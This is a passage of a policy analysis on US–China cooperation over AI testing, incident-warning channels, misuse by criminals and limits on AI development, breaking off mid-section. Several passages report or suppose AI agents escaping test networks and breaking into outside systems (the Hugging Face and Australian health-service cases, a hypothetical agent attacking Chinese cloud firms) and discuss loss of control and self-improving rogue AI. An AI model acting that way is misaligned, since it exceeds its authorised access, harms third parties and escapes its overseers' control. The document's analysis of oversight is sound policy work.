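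Standards can favour whoever writes them. A company that helped design a test will be ready for it, while its competitors may have to change their products. Bucknall and colleagues worried about this with telecommunications standards from China, and Cai Cuihong had a similar worry about American frameworks for assessing models.

Parallel work avoids much of this problem because it requires no common standard. Each government keeps its own tests and copies whatever it finds useful. But "best practices" can gradually become standards, especially if companies want to run one set of tests for every market. Common reporting formats would offer some protection, because readers can tell a serious test from a superficial one if the report has to state which tools the model had and how many attempts the testers made.

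Knight and Singer compared AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which compete while following shared safety standards. The comparison is encouraging because governments that share standards can still make their own judgements. In March 2019, for example, Chinese regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before American regulators did. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations, while AI testers have much less experience of which test results predict real harm.

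### What officials said in November 2026

In prepared remarks in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share "best practices" for checking advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times. "Best practices" most naturally means procedures, and the reported remarks include nothing about thresholds, results or joint tests. They also cover testing only before release, whereas Knight and Singer thought it had to continue afterwards because people use models in ways that developers never anticipated.

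In September the White House said the next exchange in the official dialogue would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Guardrails could include tests before release, but Trump's remarks don't commit either country to such tests. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations to control the technology.

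When Bessent described the results of the trip on 20 November, he spoke of human involvement in military decisions. He did not mention testing in the remarks AsiaOne published. He said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence against these models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

CNAS had expected talks to be easier if they left security out, but according to Bessent, the two presidents reached an understanding on military AI first. This is probably because leaders can agree on a broad principle in a single meeting, while exchanging test procedures requires each government to find the right specialists and decide what they may say. As of 5 December, neither government had reported an exchange of testing practices.

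## How would the two governments warn each other of an AI incident?

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but they have not said publicly which incidents it covers, who would staff it or what either government should do after a warning. The channel could be a secure telephone line or a committee that meets twice a year. The choice matters because Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in past crises, while some regular meetings between the two countries have lasted for decades, with interruptions.

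### Data, meetings and emergency calls

Proposals for incident warnings often run together three arrangements that need different people and reveal different things.

| Arrangement | When the governments would use it | What it requires | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sharing of incident data | At fixed intervals, whether or not anything serious has happened | A common definition of an incident, companies that report, and an office that removes sensitive details | Which kinds of system fail and how often, and over time which safeguards are weak |
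| Standing forum | At scheduled meetings, and after a serious incident | Named officials and technical experts, and an agreed scope | How each government investigates a failure and what it thinks the cause was |
| Emergency line | Within minutes or hours of an incident | A secure link, staff on duty day and night, a threshold for calling, and permission to call without long consultation | That something has just gone wrong, and possibly what a new model can do |

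An emergency line is mainly meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is poorly suited to explaining the accident, because nobody knows the cause in the first hours. Routine incident reports would come too late to calm a crisis, but a year of them might show that test systems in both countries keep escaping in the same way. At a forum, the two governments can check whether an earlier warning was true.

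RAND's suggestion that experts discuss incident reporting is more modest than any of these, because the experts could compare their countries' reporting rules without exchanging any reports.

Chinese companies already have to report some incidents, as RAND noted, while the US federal government depends heavily on what American developers choose to tell it. Washington might therefore find it harder than Beijing to keep a promise to share incident data, even if American officials were more willing.

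### The IAPS incident dialogue

IAPS has proposed a single body that would do all three jobs. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published their plan in September 2026, the month of the Washington summit. Elmgren had previewed the research after the Beijing summit with a colleague, in Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The proposed dialogue, AIRID for short, would have four functions:

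- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying the other government of an incident;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would run the dialogue and oversee subgroups, each with a lead agency or organisation. The two governments would appoint representatives to head it, as they did for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, their annual high-level talks from 2009 to 2016. The subgroups would cover military and non-military matters and include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would introduce the structure in phases and meet regularly.

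Godek and Elmgren modelled this on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They concluded from it and similar arrangements that the two countries can keep a dialogue on shared risks going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both governments see some practical or strategic value in taking part. They also thought the governments should build their lines of communication now, before a crisis.

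Including industry is the most useful departure from the maritime model, because officials often learn what an AI model did from the company that built it, whereas naval officers know what their own ships did. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said that private companies were a key element missing from the alert system the United States had proposed. Company staff would make the meetings more informative but also more sensitive, since they know things about unreleased models that their government may not want a rival to hear.

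It would be hard to keep the forum's scope narrow. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a practice called distillation. The Chinese government called the charge groundless. An American delegate could easily describe distillation as an AI security incident, and a Chinese delegate could reply with a complaint about chip controls. If the forum accepted either subject, it would soon be handling the same disputes as the trade talks.

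Godek and Elmgren would also adapt the maritime talks, the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Defense Telephone Link to handle emergencies involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that malfunctions near a foreign ship. The Defense Telephone Link, a secure line between the two defence ministries, has a poor record.

### Calls that went unanswered

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. American officials called their Chinese counterparts about it. The equipment worked, but the Chinese officials refused to take the call. China's defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

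Lim and Kok gave an earlier example from 1999, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and American officials could not reach anyone in Beijing. This is the closer parallel to an AI incident, because the Americans had caused serious harm by accident and wanted to say so. Many people in China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

Such calls fail, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, because nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response. That "may take days if not longer", Freeman wrote in a January article for *War on the Rocks* (quoted in Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own.

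If Freeman is right, a line that depends on conversation will usually be slow, whatever the subject. But a warning could be sent as a written message. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm that it had arrived and pass it up without saying anything on China's behalf. China's leaders would then at least have the American account while they decided what to do. This would not help if they had decided, as in 2023, to respond by refusing contact.

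The United States and the Soviet Union built something similar. Under a 1987 agreement, they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange short messages in fixed formats over a secure link that is always open. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, described how the American and Russian centres use it to send notifications required by arms control treaties. Staff also use the link for ordinary messages between crises, so a message on it does not by itself suggest an emergency. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought that agreeing on message formats could also force the American and Chinese governments to settle technical and organisational questions about AI that they have so far avoided.

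The centres work partly because treaties specify what each government must report. The United States and China have no such treaty on AI, so an official who is unsure whether to send an embarrassing message can decide that it isn't necessary.

### Would a regular forum last longer?

As the September summit ended, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argued in the commentary *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The commentary's agreement with IAPS is not entirely independent, because Steven Kelly of the institute had travelled to China with Elmgren in late April to discuss loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts the visit.

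A regular meeting would probably survive some tensions that would stop a telephone call, because the governments fix its date before they know what the crisis will be. The officials who attend already have instructions from their superiors, whereas a duty officer who answers the phone may have none. A call also needs an answer when leaders are angriest, while a meeting can take place a month later. Officials who have met several times are also more likely to know whom to call and how to interpret what the other person says.

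The maritime agreement supports only part of this. It did not prevent the April 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot, but the talks continued in later years. The Chinese government cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Chinese officials were therefore refusing both the calls and the meetings when the balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

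Cancelling a meeting is an easy way for a government to show displeasure, and it works better when the forum is well known. But the maritime talks have resumed after being cancelled. Once the two governments wanted to talk about safety at sea again, they already had an agreement, a list of subjects and officers who knew the procedure, so they did not have to negotiate new arrangements. Godek and Elmgren's condition, that both governments see some value in a dialogue, seems to explain more of this history than the regular schedule does.

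Official talks on AI have been more fragile, with a two-year gap after the Geneva meeting. A fixed schedule might have shortened that gap, but the US administration changed during it, and that could have ended a scheduled series too.

The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has continued since 2019 through several bad periods. Brookings attributed this to mutual interest and said mutual trust had little to do with it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, made a similar argument about the official alert system, saying it requires the governments only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. But an unofficial dialogue is easier to sustain than an alert system, because neither government gains much by stopping it.

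A forum cannot replace an emergency line for preventing a war by mistake. But it might make the line more likely to work, by giving the people at each end some practice and an agreed form of words. It would also be where the two governments could find out afterwards whether a warning had been honest.

### An AI agent attacks companies in the other country

AI agents have already broken into outside networks by accident. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts cases, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the companies' models did so during internal testing. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Lim and Kok. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model also got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, though the company found no evidence that it had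 reached individual patients' records. Tsinghua CISS cited the Hugging Face case as a reason for the United States and China to keep talking.

Suppose the next victims are Chinese. An American developer is testing an unreleased agent when it escapes the test network. Over a weekend, it breaks into three Chinese cloud companies in search of computing power, and one of them serves hospitals.

The Chinese companies would probably detect the incident. Their security staff would see an intruder arriving from rented servers in a third country, but could not tell whether it was a person or a program, or who sent it. The developer's logs would show what happened if somebody read them in time. The US government might be the last to know. Al-Sayed noted that some recent break-ins became public only because companies reported them, sometimes months later, and that American rules encourage but do not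 require developers to let the government examine their models.

Beijing could therefore know about the attack before Washington knew about the agent. In that case, Beijing should send the first message, asking whether the attack came from the United States. A channel designed only for governments to report their own incidents would not allow for that question.

A system like the nuclear centres would have some use for AI even if governments did not regulate the companies, though Al-Sayed concluded that it would then be pointless. An American official who had learned of the attack from the news could still tell Beijing that the government had not ordered it. But the warning would come late, and the official would have to rely on the developer's word.

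**What triggers a warning?** The governments could choose among several thresholds, each with a different weakness:

- *The amount of damage.* This is easy to explain, but officials may not know the damage until the danger of a misunderstanding has passed.
- *The kind of target.* Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, proposed special protection for energy, finance and healthcare. The developer in this example might not realise that the cloud company serves hospitals.
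- *Loss of control.* The developer would report as soon as an agent had left its network and nobody could confirm that it had stopped. This gives the earliest warning and would also produce the most false alarms.

The last of these is probably the best place to start for cross-border attacks, but the governments would need to write out the condition in full, because American and Chinese experts define "loss of control" differently.

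The warning could be very short. For example, a US official could tell China that an agent being tested at an American company has entered Chinese networks, that the US government did not order this, and that the company is trying to stop it, and then list the server addresses the agent is using. Jiang, who wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, thought a caller should be able to describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Under investigation" would often be the honest choice, since the caller might not yet know whether an employee released the agent on purpose.

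Speed matters more if defence is also automated. Jiang imagined a scenario in which a defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. In the earlier example, a Chinese company's defences might strike back at the rented servers, and the American developer might then report an attack from China.

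**What might each government withhold?** Washington would want to withhold the name and abilities of the unreleased model, and anything US intelligence agencies had learned by watching Chinese networks. The hardest decision would be whether to disclose the software flaw that the agent used to get in. Chinese companies need to know about the flaw to fix it, but Chinese hackers could use the same information against American companies that haven't fixed it yet. The governments could reduce this problem by telling the software's maker first, though that would add a delay of some hours.

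Beijing would also have secrets to protect, since a full account of the damage would show an adversary where Chinese networks are weak. Beijing might therefore disclose very little in its reply about which companies the agent had entered or what it had found there.

The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing as one whose company had made a mistake. Server addresses help, because Chinese engineers can block them and see whether the intrusions stop. An admission that could hurt the sender, such as the name of the developer, also helps, though neither is proof. A later meeting at which engineers went through the logs together would be more convincing, and officials who knew it was coming would have a reason not to lie in the first message.

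The example becomes harder if the agent runs on a Chinese model with public weights and its operator is in a third country. The Chinese developer would see nothing unusual and the Chinese government would have nothing to report, even though the victims would be American. Bessent has described the official channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, but it is unclear whether that would include this case.

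Another recent event would be a hard case for any definition of an AI incident. In the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report that Biddle summarised, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. An AI error nearly caused a confrontation between nuclear powers, although no system had escaped and nobody had hacked anything. American officials would have been unlikely to report this to Beijing, because they would have had to admit both the error and the plan to board the ship. Asking Beijing about the cargo would have been more useful than sending a warning, though it would have alerted the crew if the report had been right.

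### What the governments have agreed

Bessent first described the idea in public on 20 September 2026, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. He said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. The two governments' statements six days later, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, each covered the system in one sentence.

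In November Bessent called it a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models, which sounds like an emergency line. He did not mention sharing routine data or a joint review afterwards, although the wider AI dialogue could cover these. His two descriptions also imply different thresholds, since the theft of a million customers' records would be serious but might not threaten national security.

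EconoTimes found on 17 November that the public documents did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents governments should report or what they should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country might still misread a technical accident as an attack. In September, Sun had said that designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures were missing.

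The Shenzhen summit two days later does not seem to have filled these gaps. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent spoke afterwards about military decisions and chips. Xinhua reported that the two governments would draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include the channel. By 5 December, neither government had published a threshold, a list of contacts or a procedure for following up a warning, or announced that the channel was operating.

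Choosing the staff may take longer than installing the equipment. Asia Society found no single suitable institution in either country. It listed nine American bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury. In China, ministries, regulators, the security services and the military share the responsibility. Baptista and Chen pointed out that China has one advantage, because its foreign ministry's arms control department formally handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The US government has no equivalent office.

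At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November, China's defence ministry said in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military arrangement will fit with the AI channel. In the first hour of a cyberattack, nobody may know whether a company, a criminal or an army is behind it, so an official would not know which channel to use to send a warning.

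## Is misuse by criminals and terrorists the easiest place to start?

Misuse by criminals and terrorists is probably the easiest AI danger for the two governments to agree on, since neither gains if a terrorist makes a pathogen or a gang shuts down a power grid. Acting on that agreement is harder because most of China's strongest models are free to download, some hackers work for governments, and a detailed warning about a threat can teach someone how to carry it out.

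### A loss for both countries

The United States and China are both potential targets of terrorist attacks, so both gain from preventing them. In many disputes over AI, by contrast, one government's gain is the other's loss. If Chinese companies get better chips, for example, the American lead shrinks. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at Brookings, made this case before the Beijing summit in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview with Ryan Hass. He thought the two countries could take precautions together without trusting each other or competing any less.

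An attack on one country could also hurt the other's economy. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who compared the global effects of a cyberattack on China's factories to those of the Covid pandemic.

The two countries' interests are closer on biology than on hacking. A pathogen can spread across borders no matter who releases it, but a hacking gang can choose to attack only American companies, and Chinese officials might then feel little urgency about stopping it. Both governments have also renounced biological weapons by treaty. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a ban on using AI to make such weapons as one of the small agreements to start with, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The governments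 would give up little by agreeing to this ban, but it would not bind terrorists.

### What American officials said in May 2026

Before Trump's trip to Beijing, Treasury officials said the presidents planned to discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". Bessent then told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* published the remarks. Bessent probably meant the most advanced models, because he had just described the growing power of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The developers of those models can refuse a customer, which is impossible with a model that anyone can download.

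Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing but that he wanted some. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the dialogue in general terms. Clearer Chinese support for this topic came in July, when the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks.

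The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, treated Bessent's remark as a sign that the major powers were converging on the gravest dangers, but one interview is weak evidence of that. Six months later, the governments have announced an incident channel but no protocol on non-state actors. By November, Bessent was describing the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", ChinaTechNews.com reported.

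### Chan's three steps

The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua discussed misuse before the presidents did. Early in 2026, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collected an essay by Chan and replies from three other participants. MacCarthy and Schonander described the collection as a report on a common understanding, but each participant signed only their own essay. That makes it weaker evidence of agreement than a text both delegations had to approve.

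Chan proposed three steps, in this order:

1. The countries would adopt common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons.
2. They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, such as what those people typed, how they behaved and what they seemed to want.
3. They would set up emergency channels, both formal and informal.

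Suppose an American company catches a gang using its chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital network, and closes the gang's accounts. The gang could move to a Chinese service with weaker safeguards, which Chan called "safety arbitrage". Under common guidelines, the Chinese service would also refuse to help, and a description of the gang's methods would help its staff recognise the gang. If the gang attacked anyway and made the attack look Chinese, officials could use the emergency channel to work out who was responsible before either government retaliated.

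In the May interview, Chan kept the same order but asked for less. Chan now described the guidelines as "nonbinding" and the information sharing as "limited". The essay had suggested sharing which individuals or groups might be behind an attempt, while the interview mentioned only categories of attacker. The governments have started with Chan's third step.

### A slower sequence

MacCarthy and Schonander's July article for Brookings covered dangerous malfunctions as well as misuse. They did not number their recommendations, but their reasoning implies roughly this order:

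1. Technical experts from government agencies meet regularly, along with officials senior enough to match those in the other delegation.
2. They agree on a short list of risks and compare how they test for them.
3. They compare ways to reduce the risks, such as techniques that keep a model inside a safe environment. They might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens.
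4. The governments announce any conclusions they share, without making formal commitments.
5. Red lines and limits on releasing models come last, if at all, once there is some trust.

Other countries could join over time, provided the forum did not become a regulator.

They modeled the fourth step on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, each government had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of the decision to use the weapons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

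This sequence puts off the part of Chan's plan that would prevent safety arbitrage. In May, MacCarthy and Schonander endorsed Chan's nonbinding guidelines, but by July they advised the governments not to aim even for shared norms. Their approach is easier to begin because it requires no agreement. But if the two countries' companies keep different safeguards, the gang in the example can still move to the service with weaker safeguards.

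### How Xiao Qian ranks the topics

On 3 September 2026, Tsinghua's CISS published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, a commentary by Xiao (2026). It sorts possible topics for cooperation into three groups of risk taken from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the dangers of advanced AI.

| Group | Joint work Xiao suggests | Xiao's judgement |
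|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Special protection for some kinds of infrastructure; voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities; compatible labels for AI-generated content; action against deepfakes and fraud | Perhaps the most promising area, with the clearest opportunity for early cooperation |
| Malfunctions of advanced systems | Testing methods, incident reporting, classifying risks and responsible release, with a regular technical working group | Some room for agreement despite the rivalry |
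| Systemic risks, meaning broad effects on society | Protecting children; jobs, retraining and education | Possibly the least politically sensitive area, and so the easiest place to show goodwill |

Xiao thus puts misuse first but calls a different group of topics the easiest. These judgements are compatible because a topic can be harmless to discuss but offer little to gain. For example, each government can protect children under its own laws, whatever the other does.

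Some of the measures in the first group would not bind criminals. Terrorists will ignore a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities, so the list is in effect a promise by governments about their own hacking. Xiao also named biological misuse as a logical starting point, but the specific proposals are mostly about cyberattacks and synthetic media.

The ranking is Xiao's own, not an agreed position of the centre. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published in May, the centre's researcher Sun (2026) listed biological risks and terrorist use alongside loss of control, false outputs and deepfakes, without putting any of them first. Sun also wanted the two countries to work together on unemployment and on using AI to forecast disasters.

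### Where the American and Chinese authors differ

All of these authors regard misuse by non-state actors as a danger to both countries, as did the people experienced in US–China dialogues whom ChinaTalk polled. None of them wants to begin with a binding treaty. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant who replied to Chan, wrote that the aim was to keep dangerous abilities from third parties, not to hold back either country's AI. MacCarthy and Schonander also did not want the talks to become a way to limit Chinese models.

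Zheng and Chan disagreed about how much the United States and China could do without other countries. Zheng thought cooperation between the two was necessary but far from sufficient, because attackers would look for the least regulated systems anywhere. Zheng wanted the two governments to agree on red lines and then promote them through the United Nations. Chan wanted the United States to be central to shaping the rules, so that China could not set them alone.

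Unlike Chan, Qi Haotian, the other Chinese participant to reply, added the condition that precautions should not widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries. Qi therefore favored precautions that target specific dangerous uses and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI. An American official could accept this principle and still disagree about which uses to restrict.

The proposals also differ on sanctions. Xiao thought political obstacles were greater than technical ones, and advised the governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to separate safety talks from export controls entirely. The Shenzhen summit in November gives their view some support. The US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met, according to AsiaOne, and Bessent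 still reported an understanding on military AI. But agreeing on a broad principle about human control takes less goodwill than holding regular exchanges between specialists would.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, close a user's account or see what the user asks. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that almost all Chinese models are released this way.

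In the earlier example, the gang could download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards. The developer would have no account to close and no record of conversations to share, so Chan's first two steps would do little. In May, MacCarthy and Schonander cited a test in which a Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Better refusals would stop some careless or unskilled users, but not someone able to retrain the model.

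MacCarthy and Schonander called the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and recommended that the two countries work on it together. But they would not use the talks to press China to publish fewer models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. The US government is poorly placed to ask because its own policy encourages open models. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to counter China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

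The Chinese participants did not solve the problem either. Zheng accepted that governments could not control AI as they control nuclear materials, and proposed focusing on the most catastrophic uses. But Zheng also wanted to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, without explaining how this would work for a model already on thousands of computers.

Open models can also help defenders. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models against the OpenAI agents that hacked the company. The models' safeguards blocked the staff, Roytburg reported, so they used an open Chinese model. This helped, but defenders can get such help without the models being available to everyone. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws, so that they could strengthen their systems.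 By July the programme had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese defenders therefore have more reason than most to want powerful open models.

Guarding against attacks may be more practical than controlling models. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who also replied to Chan, suggested screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. This could stop someone from building a pathogen regardless of which model helped design it. In cybersecurity, companies could use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before open models become good enough to exploit them. Neither measure would require Beijing or Washington to change its policy on open models.

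### Hackers who work for governments

American officials have long accused the Chinese government of using private contractors for hacking, and Chinese officials accuse US intelligence agencies of attacking Chinese networks. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted hackers linked to the Chinese state among the problems the May summit left unresolved. It said Trump's comments afterwards, which seemed to equate the two countries' conduct in cyberspace, may have increased the uncertainty.

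Sharing information about attackers is risky because they may work for the government receiving it. If an American official described such a group to Beijing, the Chinese state would learn that its group had been caught. The governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorist lists, but China still treats it as a terrorist threat. A Chinese request for information about "terrorist" users could therefore concern people whom Washington regards as dissidents.

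Qi acknowledged that one cannot cleanly separate states from non-state actors, since models, staff and software move between them. Qi therefore proposed involving companies, researchers and international organisations, much as laboratories and health authorities warn one another about disease outbreaks. Companies could then share technical signs of an attack without determining who employed the attackers. This would help stop intrusions, but it would not make either government restrain its own hackers.

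Xiao's lists of unacceptable activities and protected infrastructure would address that more directly. A promise to leave hospitals alone, for example, could cover contractors as well as officials. Each government would still struggle to prove that the other had broken the promise, because hackers can disguise where an attack comes from. Chan noted that the two countries had cooperated before on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, but acknowledged that this cooperation was limited.

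### How much to say about a threat

Chan's essay suggests sharing examples of what attackers typed and what the model answered. If the model had given dangerous help, the example would show other attackers how to get the same help. The essays give no rule for deciding which details to leave out.

Knight and Singer's proposal to withhold specific findings would rule out such examples. Qi suggested that Track II participants work through scenarios together, and an invented scenario can leave out the instructions for causing harm.

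A warning about biology could follow the same principle. A company might report that several accounts, paid for in the same way, had split a request about growing a dangerous pathogen into harmless-looking questions. Another company could search for that pattern without seeing the exact questions or the answers. But R. David Edelman doubted on the Brookings podcast that Trump and Xi would be able to discuss something as sensitive as AI and bioterrorism.

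Warnings about software flaws need more detail. As with the incident channel, it is often safest to give them first to the software's maker.

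## Should the agenda include limits on AI development itself?

The two governments could usefully prepare for limits on AI development now, but are unlikely to agree on any soon. Neither could yet check that the other was complying with most such limits. Writers on the subject mainly disagree about what to do in the meantime.

A limit on development restricts what a company may build, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. A government might cap the computing power used to train one model, or make a developer stop when a model shows a certain ability. Limits on release are different, and the United States already has some. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Limits on release would not have stopped the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, because the models responsible were still inside the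 companies.

### Five problems and the incentives they create

Much of the case for limits concerns AGI, or AI at or above human level. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company that could produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers at the touch of a button. A country with that ability might suddenly be able to break into almost any network.

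A RAND paper that summer considered how the race to AGI could lead the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation. Mitre's five problems, considered individually, seem to lead towards different outcomes.

| Problem | Reasons to compete or fight | Reasons to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| "Wonder weapons" that give one country a sudden military advantage | Get them first, or sabotage a rival that is about to | Neither country would have to fear a surprise |
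| Systemic shifts in economic and military power | The leader may take most of the gains | Weak, though each economy still depends on the other |
| Non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction | Weak | Strong, since an engineered disease could reach both countries |
| Artificial entities with agency, which might act outside human control | Cut corners if the rival seems to be doing so | Strong, since a runaway system could harm both |
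| Instability, in which the race itself makes war more likely | Strike early if waiting looks worse | Strong, since neither wants a war by mistake |

Exchanging information can help with the last three problems. It does little about wonder weapons, because a country that learns its rival is close to building one has more reason to hurry. A limit on development could directly address the fear that the rival will get one first, but wonder weapons are also where each country has the most to lose if it holds back and the other cheats.

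RAND's researchers concluded that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes, but would require "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort". They wanted that effort to begin at once and lay a foundation for cooperation, but they did not propose a cap on AI development.

### Plans for later

RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) is more clearly about preparation. Assurance means evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to the discussion site Society Speaks, the paper assumes that the United States benefits from keeping future engagement with China possible, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so.

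A contingency plan is attractive because American officials can work on it without Beijing's consent. They can pay for research on verification, decide which agency would run it, and draft terms without giving China anything. The plan also needs conditions for putting it into effect. These might include an accident that frightened both governments, or a verification method that engineers in both countries had tested and failed to fool. Unless the conditions are agreed in advance, officials may spend the first weeks after an accident arguing about whether it was serious enough to trigger the plan.

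Asia Society also warned that without capable agencies to carry out a plan, an endorsement by the two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process". It noted that much of the leadership of American agencies changes every four years. It expected a set of layered arrangements over one to two years rather than one arms-control treaty.

RAND authors disagree about whether limits should be the goal. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, however fast AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International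 Security* (2025), some contributors thought traditional arms control was a poor fit for AGI.

### The case for raising the subject now

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* in September 2026, shortly before the first session of the official dialogue. In it, staff members Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz argued that American officials should ask China outright whether it would consider ways to moderate the speed of AI development. The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The letter did not explain how pacing would work.

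Conner and colleagues worried about loss of control. AI models already help to build their successors, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human help. Methods of control might then fall behind. They argued that more chips or money would not solve this, because researchers need more time.

They thought Beijing might listen out of self-interest. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Party is probably confident in its control over Chinese laboratories, so it would have more reason to fear an American company that rushed out a model under pressure from investors. This argument rests on a guess about Chinese leaders' thinking.

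The Center proposed five results for the September talks:

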